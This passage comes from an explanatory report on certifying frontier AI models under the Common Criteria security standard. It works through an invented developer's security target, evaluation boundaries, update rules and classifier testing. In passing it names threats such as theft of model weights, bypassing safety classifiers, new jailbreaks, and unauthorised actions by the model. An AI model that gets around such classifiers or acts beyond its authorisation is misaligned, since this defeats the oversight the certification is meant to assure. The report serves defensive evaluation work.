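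Changing who pays for evaluations would not solve everything, because readers can misunderstand an honest evaluation as easily as a lenient one. At a workshop held by the US National Academies, one panellist said of the ratings from the government-run era that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

A narrow boundary is also attractive because few buyers look for it. Patel argues that evaluators finish their work knowing which functions they tested thoroughly, which they could barely reach, and how far they searched for vulnerabilities, but the certificate shows only that the product is certified. He suggests publishing some of the detail in machine-checkable form, but isn't sure that procurement departments would read it.

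The people who depend on a certificate may not be the product's buyers. British banks used the certification of terminals as evidence against customers who disputed withdrawals, often without disclosing the reports. Drimer and colleagues observe that Common Criteria evaluations seem most common where one party runs a system and others are harmed when it fails. Frontier AI fits that description, because a weapon built with a model's help can harm people who were never the developer's customers and have no say in where the developer draws the boundary.

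### The case for a narrow boundary

Even so, a narrow boundary is often the right choice. An evaluation can take months or years and, according to Janovsky and colleagues, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Every extra component raises the cost. It can also change, so a developer that certifies a small, stable part of its system will have to repeat the work less often.

The strongest argument for a narrower boundary is a lack of evidence about the components a wider one would include. Patel advises vendors to name, for every component inside a proposed boundary, the person or company that will provide its design documents and test access. If nobody will, the vendor should exclude the component or get a written commitment before it signs the contract. If the evaluation stalls for lack of evidence, customers get no certificate, which helps them less than a narrow one.

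Reuse is another advantage. A chip maker can have its chip evaluated once, and manufacturers of cards or passports can build on the result. AI developers could share a certified key server in much the same way. But a flaw in the shared part reaches every product that relies on it, as the ROCA vulnerability did, so somebody needs to track which certificates depend on which. Janovsky and colleagues built their map of references partly for this purpose.

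All these arguments are weakened by the fact that a vendor guided by cost and convenience may not certify what matters most. Murdoch and colleagues say that economic pressure favours whatever is most expedient. Anyone defending a narrow boundary therefore has to show that the claim is equally narrow and that somebody has checked the parts left out.

### Six tests

These tests are an attempt to turn the precedents into questions a developer, buyer or regulator could ask before an evaluation. Neither the standard nor Patel sets them out in this form. The examples use the claim that an outsider cannot steal a hosted model's weights.

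| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the boundary contain the asset? | Every copy of the weights that the claim covers is inside | The public service is inside, but researchers keep another usable copy elsewhere |
| 2. Does it contain the function that enforces the claim? | The key server is inside, and evaluators attack it | The security target assumes that the cloud provider's key vault works |
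| 3. Does it contain every route to the asset? | Evaluators have a complete list of interfaces and test the access checks on each | Staff can reach the weights through a maintenance tool that is not on the list |
| 4. Does somebody independent verify each assumption? | A named assessor has inspected the server room, and the buyer can read the result | The security target states that the room is secure, and nobody has looked |
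| 5. Is the evaluated configuration the one in use? | The running service can prove that it matches the certified version | The developer replaced the certified version months ago |
| 6. Would a buyer's one-sentence summary of the certificate be true? | "A laboratory found no way for a moderately capable outsider to copy the weights from the public service" | "The model is certified secure" |

The answers depend on what the developer claims. If the claim is that users cannot get dangerous help, the asset in the first test is the service's safe behaviour, and the enforcing function includes both the classifiers and the software that acts on their outputs. A boundary around the classifiers alone therefore fails the second and third tests.

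The fourth test is the hardest for a hosted model, because customers cannot inspect the developer's premises. The Ware Report's solution was to have inspectors certify each installation as well as the system's design, including the procedures and organisation around the equipment, and repeat the work from time to time. Murdoch and colleagues note that Common Criteria covers only the design. Inspecting installations is much more realistic for a frontier model, which may run in a few dozen data centres, than for Windows, which runs in too many offices to inspect.

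For the fifth test, Patel recommends giving each product a command that reports whether it is still in its evaluated configuration. A hosted service could use remote attestation for this, if customers or an outside auditor, and not just the developer, can see the result.

The sixth test needs somebody who has not read the security target. The developer could show a few typical buyers the certificate and the planned announcement, ask each for a one-sentence summary, and compare the summaries with the security target. It should also ask what kind of attacker they think the evaluation assumed. A buyer who answers "the Chinese government" has misunderstood an evaluation that assumed an attacker with basic attack potential, even if the summary is otherwise right.

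Windows 2000 passes the first two tests, since the users' files and the access controls were inside the boundary, but it fails the third when used as a server on the internet. The IBM module fails the second test, and Clavister's announcement fails the sixth. The PIN terminal also fails the sixth, because "evaluated" sounded like "certified", although its main fault was that it did not meet its requirements. The Infineon chips could have passed all six, so the tests can show only whether an evaluation is aimed at the right thing, not whether the evaluators are good enough to find the flaws. Outside researchers with permission to attack the product may be the best check on the evaluators' skill.

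A developer that fails a test can widen the boundary, pay someone to verify an assumption, or claim less. Widening the boundary is the most expensive option and is sometimes impossible. Claiming less makes for a weaker headline but costs almost nothing. Clavister's clarification, for example, was two sentences long.

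## Writing the boundary down: a worked security target for a hosted model

Suppose that a developer called Tarnbrook wants a certificate for Tarn 4, a model that it hosts for paying customers. Tarnbrook, its model and every detail of its systems are invented. The company keeps six usable copies of the weights and offers four routes to the model:

| Copy of the weights | Route that reaches it | Classifiers on that route |
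|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Fine-tuning service | On |
| Checkpoint store | None | Not applicable |
| Evaluation cluster | Staff tools | Off |
| Own serving machines | Own API | On |
| Partner's cloud | Partner's API | On, but the partner runs them |
| Backup | None | Not applicable |

New releases go from the checkpoint store to the serving machines. The fine-tuning service trains and runs customers' versions on a separate part of the training cluster. Tarnbrook owns its serving machines, which use confidential computing, and keeps them in a data centre that another company operates.

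Tarnbrook wants to tell buyers that outsiders cannot steal the weights (T1) and that users cannot get dangerous help (T5). No laboratory could confirm either claim as worded, so the company needs narrower claims and a boundary that supports them.

### Eight threats against five boundaries

In this table, the serving stack includes its hardware, and the training cluster is the TOE, not a development site. "Assumed" means the security target relies on something outside the boundary to address the threat. "Absent" means the security target doesn't address the threat.

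| Threat | Weights file | Serving stack | Classifiers | Training cluster | Developer organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Theft by an outsider | Assumed | Partly claimed | Assumed | Partly claimed | Claimed |
| T2: Theft by an insider | Assumed | Partly claimed | Assumed | Partly claimed | Partly claimed |
| T3: Copying through the API | Absent | Partly claimed | Absent | Absent | Partly claimed |
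| T4: Tampering before release | Partly claimed | Partly claimed | Absent | Partly claimed | Partly claimed |
| T5: Dangerous help | Partly claimed | Absent | Partly claimed | Absent | Partly claimed |
| T6: Takeover of the servers | Assumed | Claimed | Assumed | Absent | Claimed |
| T7: Bypassing the classifiers | Absent | Partly claimed | Assumed | Partly claimed | Claimed |
| T8: Unauthorised actions by the model | Partly claimed | Partly claimed | Absent | Partly claimed | Partly claimed |

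Some entries depend on how Tarnbrook writes the security target. It could leave T8 out of a weights-only document, for example.

Only four of the 40 entries are full claims. Three are in the organisation column, and they apply only to systems that Tarnbrook controls, which excludes the partner's cloud. None of the four narrower boundaries even partly covers both of the threats that Tarnbrook wants to mention to buyers. The serving stack partly covers theft, and the classifiers partly cover dangerous help. Tarnbrook therefore needs either an evaluation of the whole company or a way to combine narrower ones.

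### Counting copies and routes

A boundary can also be compared with the list of copies and routes. Here, a boundary covers a copy if it includes the functions that guard that copy, and covers a route if it includes the functions that control access and screening along that route.

| Boundary | Copies covered, out of 6 | Routes covered, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | 0 | 0 |
| Serving stack | 1: own serving machines | 1: own API |
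| Classifiers | 0 | 0 |
| Training cluster | 2: training cluster and checkpoint store | 1: fine-tuning service |
| Developer organisation | 5: all except the partner's | 3: all except the partner's |

The weights-file boundary scores zero because it contains the file but nothing that protects it. The classifiers receive text from three routes, but other software controls what reaches them.

These counts do not measure risk. A thief needs only one copy, so covering five of the six helps little if the sixth is easy to steal. The copy on the serving machines counts once, although Tarnbrook may have loaded it onto hundreds of servers. An encrypted backup in a vault counts as much as the copy on the evaluation cluster, which researchers use every day without classifiers. Tarnbrook could raise the training cluster's score by keeping another copy there, although that would give a thief one more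 copy to steal.

The list is more useful than the totals. A buyer who knows that a certificate covers only the serving machines can ask who guards each of the other five copies, and might find the answers in an organisation-level audit.

### Three ways to join parts

Tarnbrook must join three parts: server hardware that its maker has already had certified, the serving stack, and the classifiers. *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (Common Criteria Maintenance Board, 2022) describes three relevant methods.

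Composite evaluation starts with a certified base and evaluates what another developer builds on top of it. Smartcard makers use it when they put their own software on a certified chip. For Tarnbrook, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The laboratory that evaluated the hardware writes a shortened technical report for reuse. It explains which attacks the laboratory considered, how it tested them and how well the defences worked, while leaving out some of the maker's secrets.
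2. The hardware maker agrees to send this report to the laboratory that Tarnbrook has hired.
3. Tarnbrook shows that its software follows the hardware's guidance, or explains why it is still secure where it doesn't.
4. The evaluators check that Tarnbrook has combined the right versions and that the two security targets are consistent. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023) describes the second check as ensuring that the combined product's security target does not contradict the base's.
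5. They test and attack the finished product as a whole.

The resulting assurance level applies to the whole product and can be as high as the standard allows, but the base must have been evaluated at least as thoroughly as the combined product. If the hardware's evaluation stopped at grade 3 vulnerability analysis, Tarnbrook could not use this method to reach grade 5.

Composed evaluation combines two TOEs that have already been evaluated separately. The evaluators concentrate on how the two interact and reuse the earlier results for everything else. CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (2022) defines three packages for this, CAP-A to CAP-C. CAP-A, the lowest, doesn't need the base developer's involvement, which would help if the hardware maker refused to cooperate.

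Because evaluators get limited information about the design, they consider only attackers of Enhanced-Basic potential, even under the highest package. An attack that scored 14 points or more would not make the product fail. The false technician's theft scored 21, so the product could still pass despite it, even if both parts had passed much more demanding evaluations separately.

In a multi-assurance evaluation, evaluators examine some parts of a single TOE more thoroughly than others. This would suit Tarnbrook, since the key server needs much tougher attack testing than the usage-limit counter. But the security target must conform to exactly one multi-assurance configuration, a published combination of protection profiles and add-on modules that sets the requirements for each part. No suitable profile exists for a frontier model. Tarnbrook could write one and have it evaluated as the first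 step of the same project, but it would then be writing the requirements for its own evaluation.

### Why the classifiers are difficult to join

Composite evaluation suits the hardware and the serving stack because the software relies on the chips but not the other way around. In the standard's terms, this is a layered arrangement, which both composite and composed evaluation are designed for.

The classifiers and the serving stack depend on each other, which resembles what the standard calls network or bi-directional composition. If Tarnbrook uses a probe that reads the model's activations inside the inference engine, this is closer to embedded composition, in which parts may bypass or alter one another because nothing separates them. CCMB describes both arrangements but has no dedicated method for evaluating either.

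Tarnbrook's best option is probably to treat the serving stack and the classifiers as one component and have it evaluated on top of the certified hardware. The evaluators could then test the routing directly. The drawback is that every change to a classifier would become a change to the whole certified product.

### An assumption that no part meets

Tarnbrook might be tempted to skip this work, collect a separate certificate for each part, and tell buyers that the three add up. Their assumptions could fit together like this:

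| Part | What its security target assumes | What meets the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Other software sends them every request and applies their verdicts | The serving stack, if its own security target claims this |
| Serving stack | Other software on the server cannot read the weights in memory | The hardware |
| Serving stack | Nobody can read the weights by attaching a device to the server | Nothing |
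| Hardware | Only authorised people can reach the machine | Nothing |

The serving stack relies on the hardware to stop physical attacks, and the hardware relies on the server room, which nobody has evaluated. Even if all three certificates were valid and their evaluations flawless, the false technician could still walk in and copy the weights.

In Part 5 of the standard, CCMB warns that relying on a certified platform in this way gives no formal assurance about how the parts interact or about vulnerabilities that the combination introduces.

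Composite evaluation would catch some gaps. Suppose the hardware certificate covers the processor but not its encrypted link to the accelerators. Under the standard, Tarnbrook's software may not rely on base functions that the base's own evaluation did not cover, so Tarnbrook would have to protect that traffic itself or buy hardware whose certificate covers the link.

The server room would still be a problem in a composite evaluation, because the evaluators would treat the hardware evaluation's assumption about it as true. That assumption should, however, reappear in the combined security target, where a buyer can see it.

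### Drafting the scope

A security target describes the TOE in increasing detail, first by name and version, then in an overview of a few paragraphs for people browsing catalogues, and then in a description of several pages. The description lists the TOE's hardware, firmware, software and guidance (the physical scope) and explains its security features (the logical scope). CCMB requires the two scopes to leave "no doubt" about whether a part or feature is inside the TOE.

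The name and product type must not mislead buyers either. One of the standard's examples is a firewall that is secure only if everybody who can connect through it is benign. An "AI assistant" whose answers nobody has evaluated seems just as misleading. Tarnbrook could call its product a model-serving platform, or give its type as "none", which the standard permits when no familiar type fits.

Here is how Tarnbrook might write the main parts, with a misleading version beside them:

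| Part | Clear version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Tarnbrook Serving Platform 4.2 with Screening Classifiers 7" | "Tarn 4 Secure AI Assistant" |
| Physical scope | "The servers and accelerators behind Tarnbrook's own API, with the gateway, inference engine, key server and classifiers that run on them. The annex gives each model number and software hash. The administrator's guide is included." | "Tarn 4 and its supporting components." |
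| Logical scope | "The platform identifies customers, and gives the key for the weights only to listed machines running approved software. It accepts connections only through the customer gateway, the release channel and the administration console. It sends every customer request and answer through the classifiers." | "The product protects customers and the model against attack and misuse." |
| Exclusions | "Five other copies of the weights, on the training cluster, checkpoint store, evaluation cluster, partner's cloud and backup. The partner's API, the fine-tuning service and staff tools. Copying the model by collecting its answers. Anything the model does as an agent." | "Infrastructure and third-party services belong to the operational environment." |
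| Assumptions | Three, each with an owner and outside evidence | "The environment is secure and administrators are trustworthy." |
| Public summary | "A laboratory found no way for a moderately capable outsider to copy Tarn 4's weights over the network from Tarnbrook's own service. It did not examine five other copies. Classifiers 7 blocked 96% of 2,000 dangerous test requests on that service." | "Tarn 4 is certified secure under the international Common Criteria standard." |

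Evaluators should send the misleading version back, because nobody could tell from "supporting components" whether the key server was inside the boundary. They may have less influence over the public summary if it appears only in an advertisement. Clavister's announcement caused confusion even though its security target was clear.

Tarnbrook should also expect the boundary to move while the laboratory is working. Besides the Canadian example of an expanded boundary, Patel cites a 2009 security target for Red Hat's JBoss software. Its revision history shows that the developer removed requirements in one version and added components in a later one. If the scope changes, somebody has to update the public summary too.

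### Three assumptions with owners

The security target has to state its assumptions clearly, but the standard doesn't require it to name anybody who will make sure they hold. Tarnbrook could add that information:

| Assumption | Owner | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only people on an approved list can reach the serving machines | The data-centre operator | A yearly inspection by an independent assessor, who also tries to get in; customers can read the report |
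| Nobody has extracted the signing keys from the chips | The hardware maker | The hardware's certificate and the latest re-assessment of it |
| At least one of the two employees who approve each software release is honest | Tarnbrook's head of security | An outside auditor's comparison of the approval records with the software that ran |

The second assumption is the weakest because of the TEE.fail attack. That attack needs physical access to a machine, so the second assumption depends partly on the first. The list of machines in the logical scope guards against forged reports from servers elsewhere.

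The evidence for the third assumption shows whether two people really approved each release, though it doesn't show that anyone is honest. It would probably reveal a manager who had been approving releases from both accounts.

Tarnbrook also has to state which edition of the standard the security target follows. Before drafting, it should read the corrections in CCMB's 263-page *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2025).

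### Both versions under the six tests

The six tests for narrowness give different results for the two versions:

| Test | Clear version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the asset inside? | Pass, for the one copy that the claim covers | Impossible to tell |
| 2. Is the enforcing function inside? | Pass: the key server, gateway and classifiers are inside | Probably fail: the key server may count as infrastructure |
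| 3. Is every route inside? | Pass, if evaluators find no interface beyond the three listed | Fail: there is no list |
| 4. Has somebody independent checked each assumption? | Pass for the server room, weaker for the other two | Fail |
| 5. Is the evaluated configuration in use? | Pass on the day of certification | Fail: no version is given |
| 6. Would a one-sentence summary be true? | Probably pass | Fail |

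The clear version passes the first test partly because its claim is so narrow. It doesn't cover a thief who goes to the evaluation cluster instead. A buyer who needs to know whether a foreign state could get hold of Tarn 4 would learn from the exclusions that they can't use this certificate to find out.

The sixth test depends on what a busy reader remembers. The first sentence of the clear summary includes the claim's limits, so someone who repeated only that sentence would still be accurate. The 96% figure is riskier because it applies to only one list, and people may take it as the share of all dangerous requests that the service blocks.

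The claim about dangerous help also has a gap that the table does not show, since the claim covers only Tarnbrook's own API. If the classifiers block a request there, the user could try the partner's API, where the partner runs the classifiers and no evaluator has examined them.

### Which updates leave the evaluated version behind

The fifth test gets harder to pass as soon as Tarnbrook updates anything. As Patel notes, the version of a machine-learning component changes whenever its weights change.

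The wording of the security target can reduce this problem for the theft claim. If the weights are the asset and not part of the TOE, Tarnbrook can replace them without changing the certified product, just as a company can save new files on a certified file server. The security target would say that the platform protects any weights file Tarnbrook has signed. The same approach doesn't work for the claim about dangerous help, because the classifiers screen the model's answers as well as the requests, and new weights give different answers.

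The same update can therefore affect the two claims differently:

| Update | Theft of the weights | Dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for the same engine | Little or no effect | The measured rate no longer applies |
| Retrained classifier or new threshold | Little effect if the routing stays the same | The measured rate no longer applies |
| New standing instructions to the model | No effect | Answers may change, so the list needs another run |
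| New inference engine | Major, because the engine handles decrypted weights | Probably major |
| Replacement accelerator of the same type | Only the key server's list changes | No effect |
| New type of accelerator | Probably major | Needs another run, since different hardware can change answers |

These are predictions about how a certification body would rule, since the published examples of minor and major changes come from conventional products.

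The security target should therefore list the standing instructions by hash, along with the classifier's thresholds. Companies often think of a prompt as content rather than software, and an employee may be able to change one without any of the approvals a software release needs.

### What assurance continuity allows

Schemes have a process called assurance continuity for products that change after certification. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the committee that manages the recognition arrangement's technical work, sets out three routes:

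- Maintenance is for minor changes. The developer analyses their effect and reports to the body that issued the certificate. If the body agrees that they are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a short report.
- Re-evaluation is for major changes. A laboratory examines the new version, reusing whatever results still apply, and the body issues a new certificate.
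- Re-assessment is for a product that hasn't changed when the attacks against it have. The laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis at the original grade.

A 2024 version has replaced these rules, and the Swedish scheme uses it, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). Sweden still describes the aim as extending a certificate to an updated product without a fully new certification. Japan also keeps the distinction between maintenance and re-assessment, according to IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* (2025).

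Under the 2021 rules, whether a change is minor or major depends on its effect on assurance, which can be large for a tiny code change and absent for a widespread one. New hardware underneath the TOE is usually a minor change if its interface stays the same. Changing the claimed security requirements is always major. A bug fix could be either, and a series of minor changes can add up to a major one.

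Maintenance works well for ordinary software. In March 2025, for instance, the American scheme extended a certificate from one patch level to the next (CCEVS, *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0*, 2025). The security target for the earlier patch level was six months old by then.

Tarnbrook would use the process far more often. CCDB generally allowed maintenance for up to two years after certification. If Tarnbrook released a major model every 110 days, as others have estimated for the industry, it would release six in that time and change its classifiers and prompts many more times in between. It would be hard to argue that the combined effect of these changes was minor, even if each one was minor by itself.

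Maintenance also gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. This matters more for the classifiers than for the key server, because people find new jailbreaks all the time. A re-assessment would cover new attacks, but the product may do worse than before. The developer can then publish the report, which makes the lower grade public but keeps the certificate valid until its normal expiry date, or withhold it, in which case the certificate moves to the archive.

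The underlying hardware could also delay certification, because a composite certificate relies on an up-to-date report about its base. If researchers publish a serious new attack on the chips while Tarnbrook's evaluation is under way, the certification body may want the hardware re-assessed first, and Tarnbrook can't do much to speed that up.

CCMB notes that a developer can respond to a new vulnerability by correcting the product or by changing the security target so that the vulnerability falls outside the evaluation. The second response is less reassuring, and after either one the old results may no longer be valid. A buyer renewing a contract should compare the new list of exclusions with the old one.

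### Certifying the release process

No laboratory can keep up with every update, so one proposal is to evaluate how the developer makes updates. ISO/IEC (2023) published TS 9569, a patch management extension to the standard, for this purpose.

The draft text, ISO/IEC (2022), starts from the choice between an evaluated version with a known flaw and a patched one that nobody has evaluated. Under the extension, evaluators examine the developer's patching procedures while they evaluate the original product. The procedures must state when the developer will release patches, how it will test them and how it will tell users. For each patch, the developer writes a security relevance report describing the flaws, the changes and their impact, and updates the evidence from the original evaluation.

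The draft acknowledges that this approach is limited because it does not require anyone to evaluate the patched product. The assurance comes from having checked the process beforehand.

Tarnbrook could use this for its classifiers. Before any retrained classifier goes live, the procedure might require it to block at least 95% of the fixed list and to pass a second, secret list held by the laboratory. Without the secret list, engineers could gradually train the classifier to pass the fixed list, which is published, while it got worse at everything else. A short report for each release would give the new block rates, so customers could see how they changed.

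The comparison with ordinary patches is imperfect. The draft describes a patch as source or binary code, so a certification body would have to accept a file of learned numbers as code. The draft also leaves the choice of version to the user, but Tarnbrook's customers get whichever version the company is running that day. The process therefore matters more than it does for installed software, and customers can't protect themselves if it fails.

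European rules already allow for this approach. According to the text of the EU scheme reproduced by Lexaris, assurance continuity can cover patches made under an assessed patch-management process if the certification included that process. *Proposal for new SAR components and Packages in CC for Patch Management*, from the industry group ISCI WG1, would go further by putting one of its requirement packages into site certification, so a developer might have part of its patching process assessed once for several products.

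### Certifying a stable core

The other proposal is to certify only the parts that change slowly. For Tarnbrook, these are the key server, the gateway, the access checks and the code that routes requests to the classifiers. The weights, prompts and classifiers could then change every week without affecting the certificate, as long as the routing code and its interfaces stayed the same. For ordinary products, Patel similarly advises developers to structure updates so that they touch the evaluated functions as little as possible, and says the guidance should state which kinds of update preserve the evaluated configuration.

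He also discusses both proposals for software that changes continuously, and concludes that neither is yet workable for a certification scheme and that each loses part of what a certificate now means. If only the process is certified, there is no longer any assurance that somebody examined the version in use. Certifying a core leaves out the changing parts, which in a frontier model include most of what users notice.

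Tarnbrook could combine the two. A stable core would support the claim about theft, because the functions that guard the weights don't need to change with every model. It would also support a claim that every request on Tarnbrook's own API reaches a classifier. The classifier's performance would depend on an assessed release process, and Tarnbrook would publish the block rates separately for each version. Tarnbrook would then have to remove the 96% figure from the certificate's public summary. For buyers who care mostly about dangerous help, the certificate would cover only whether requests reach the classifier.
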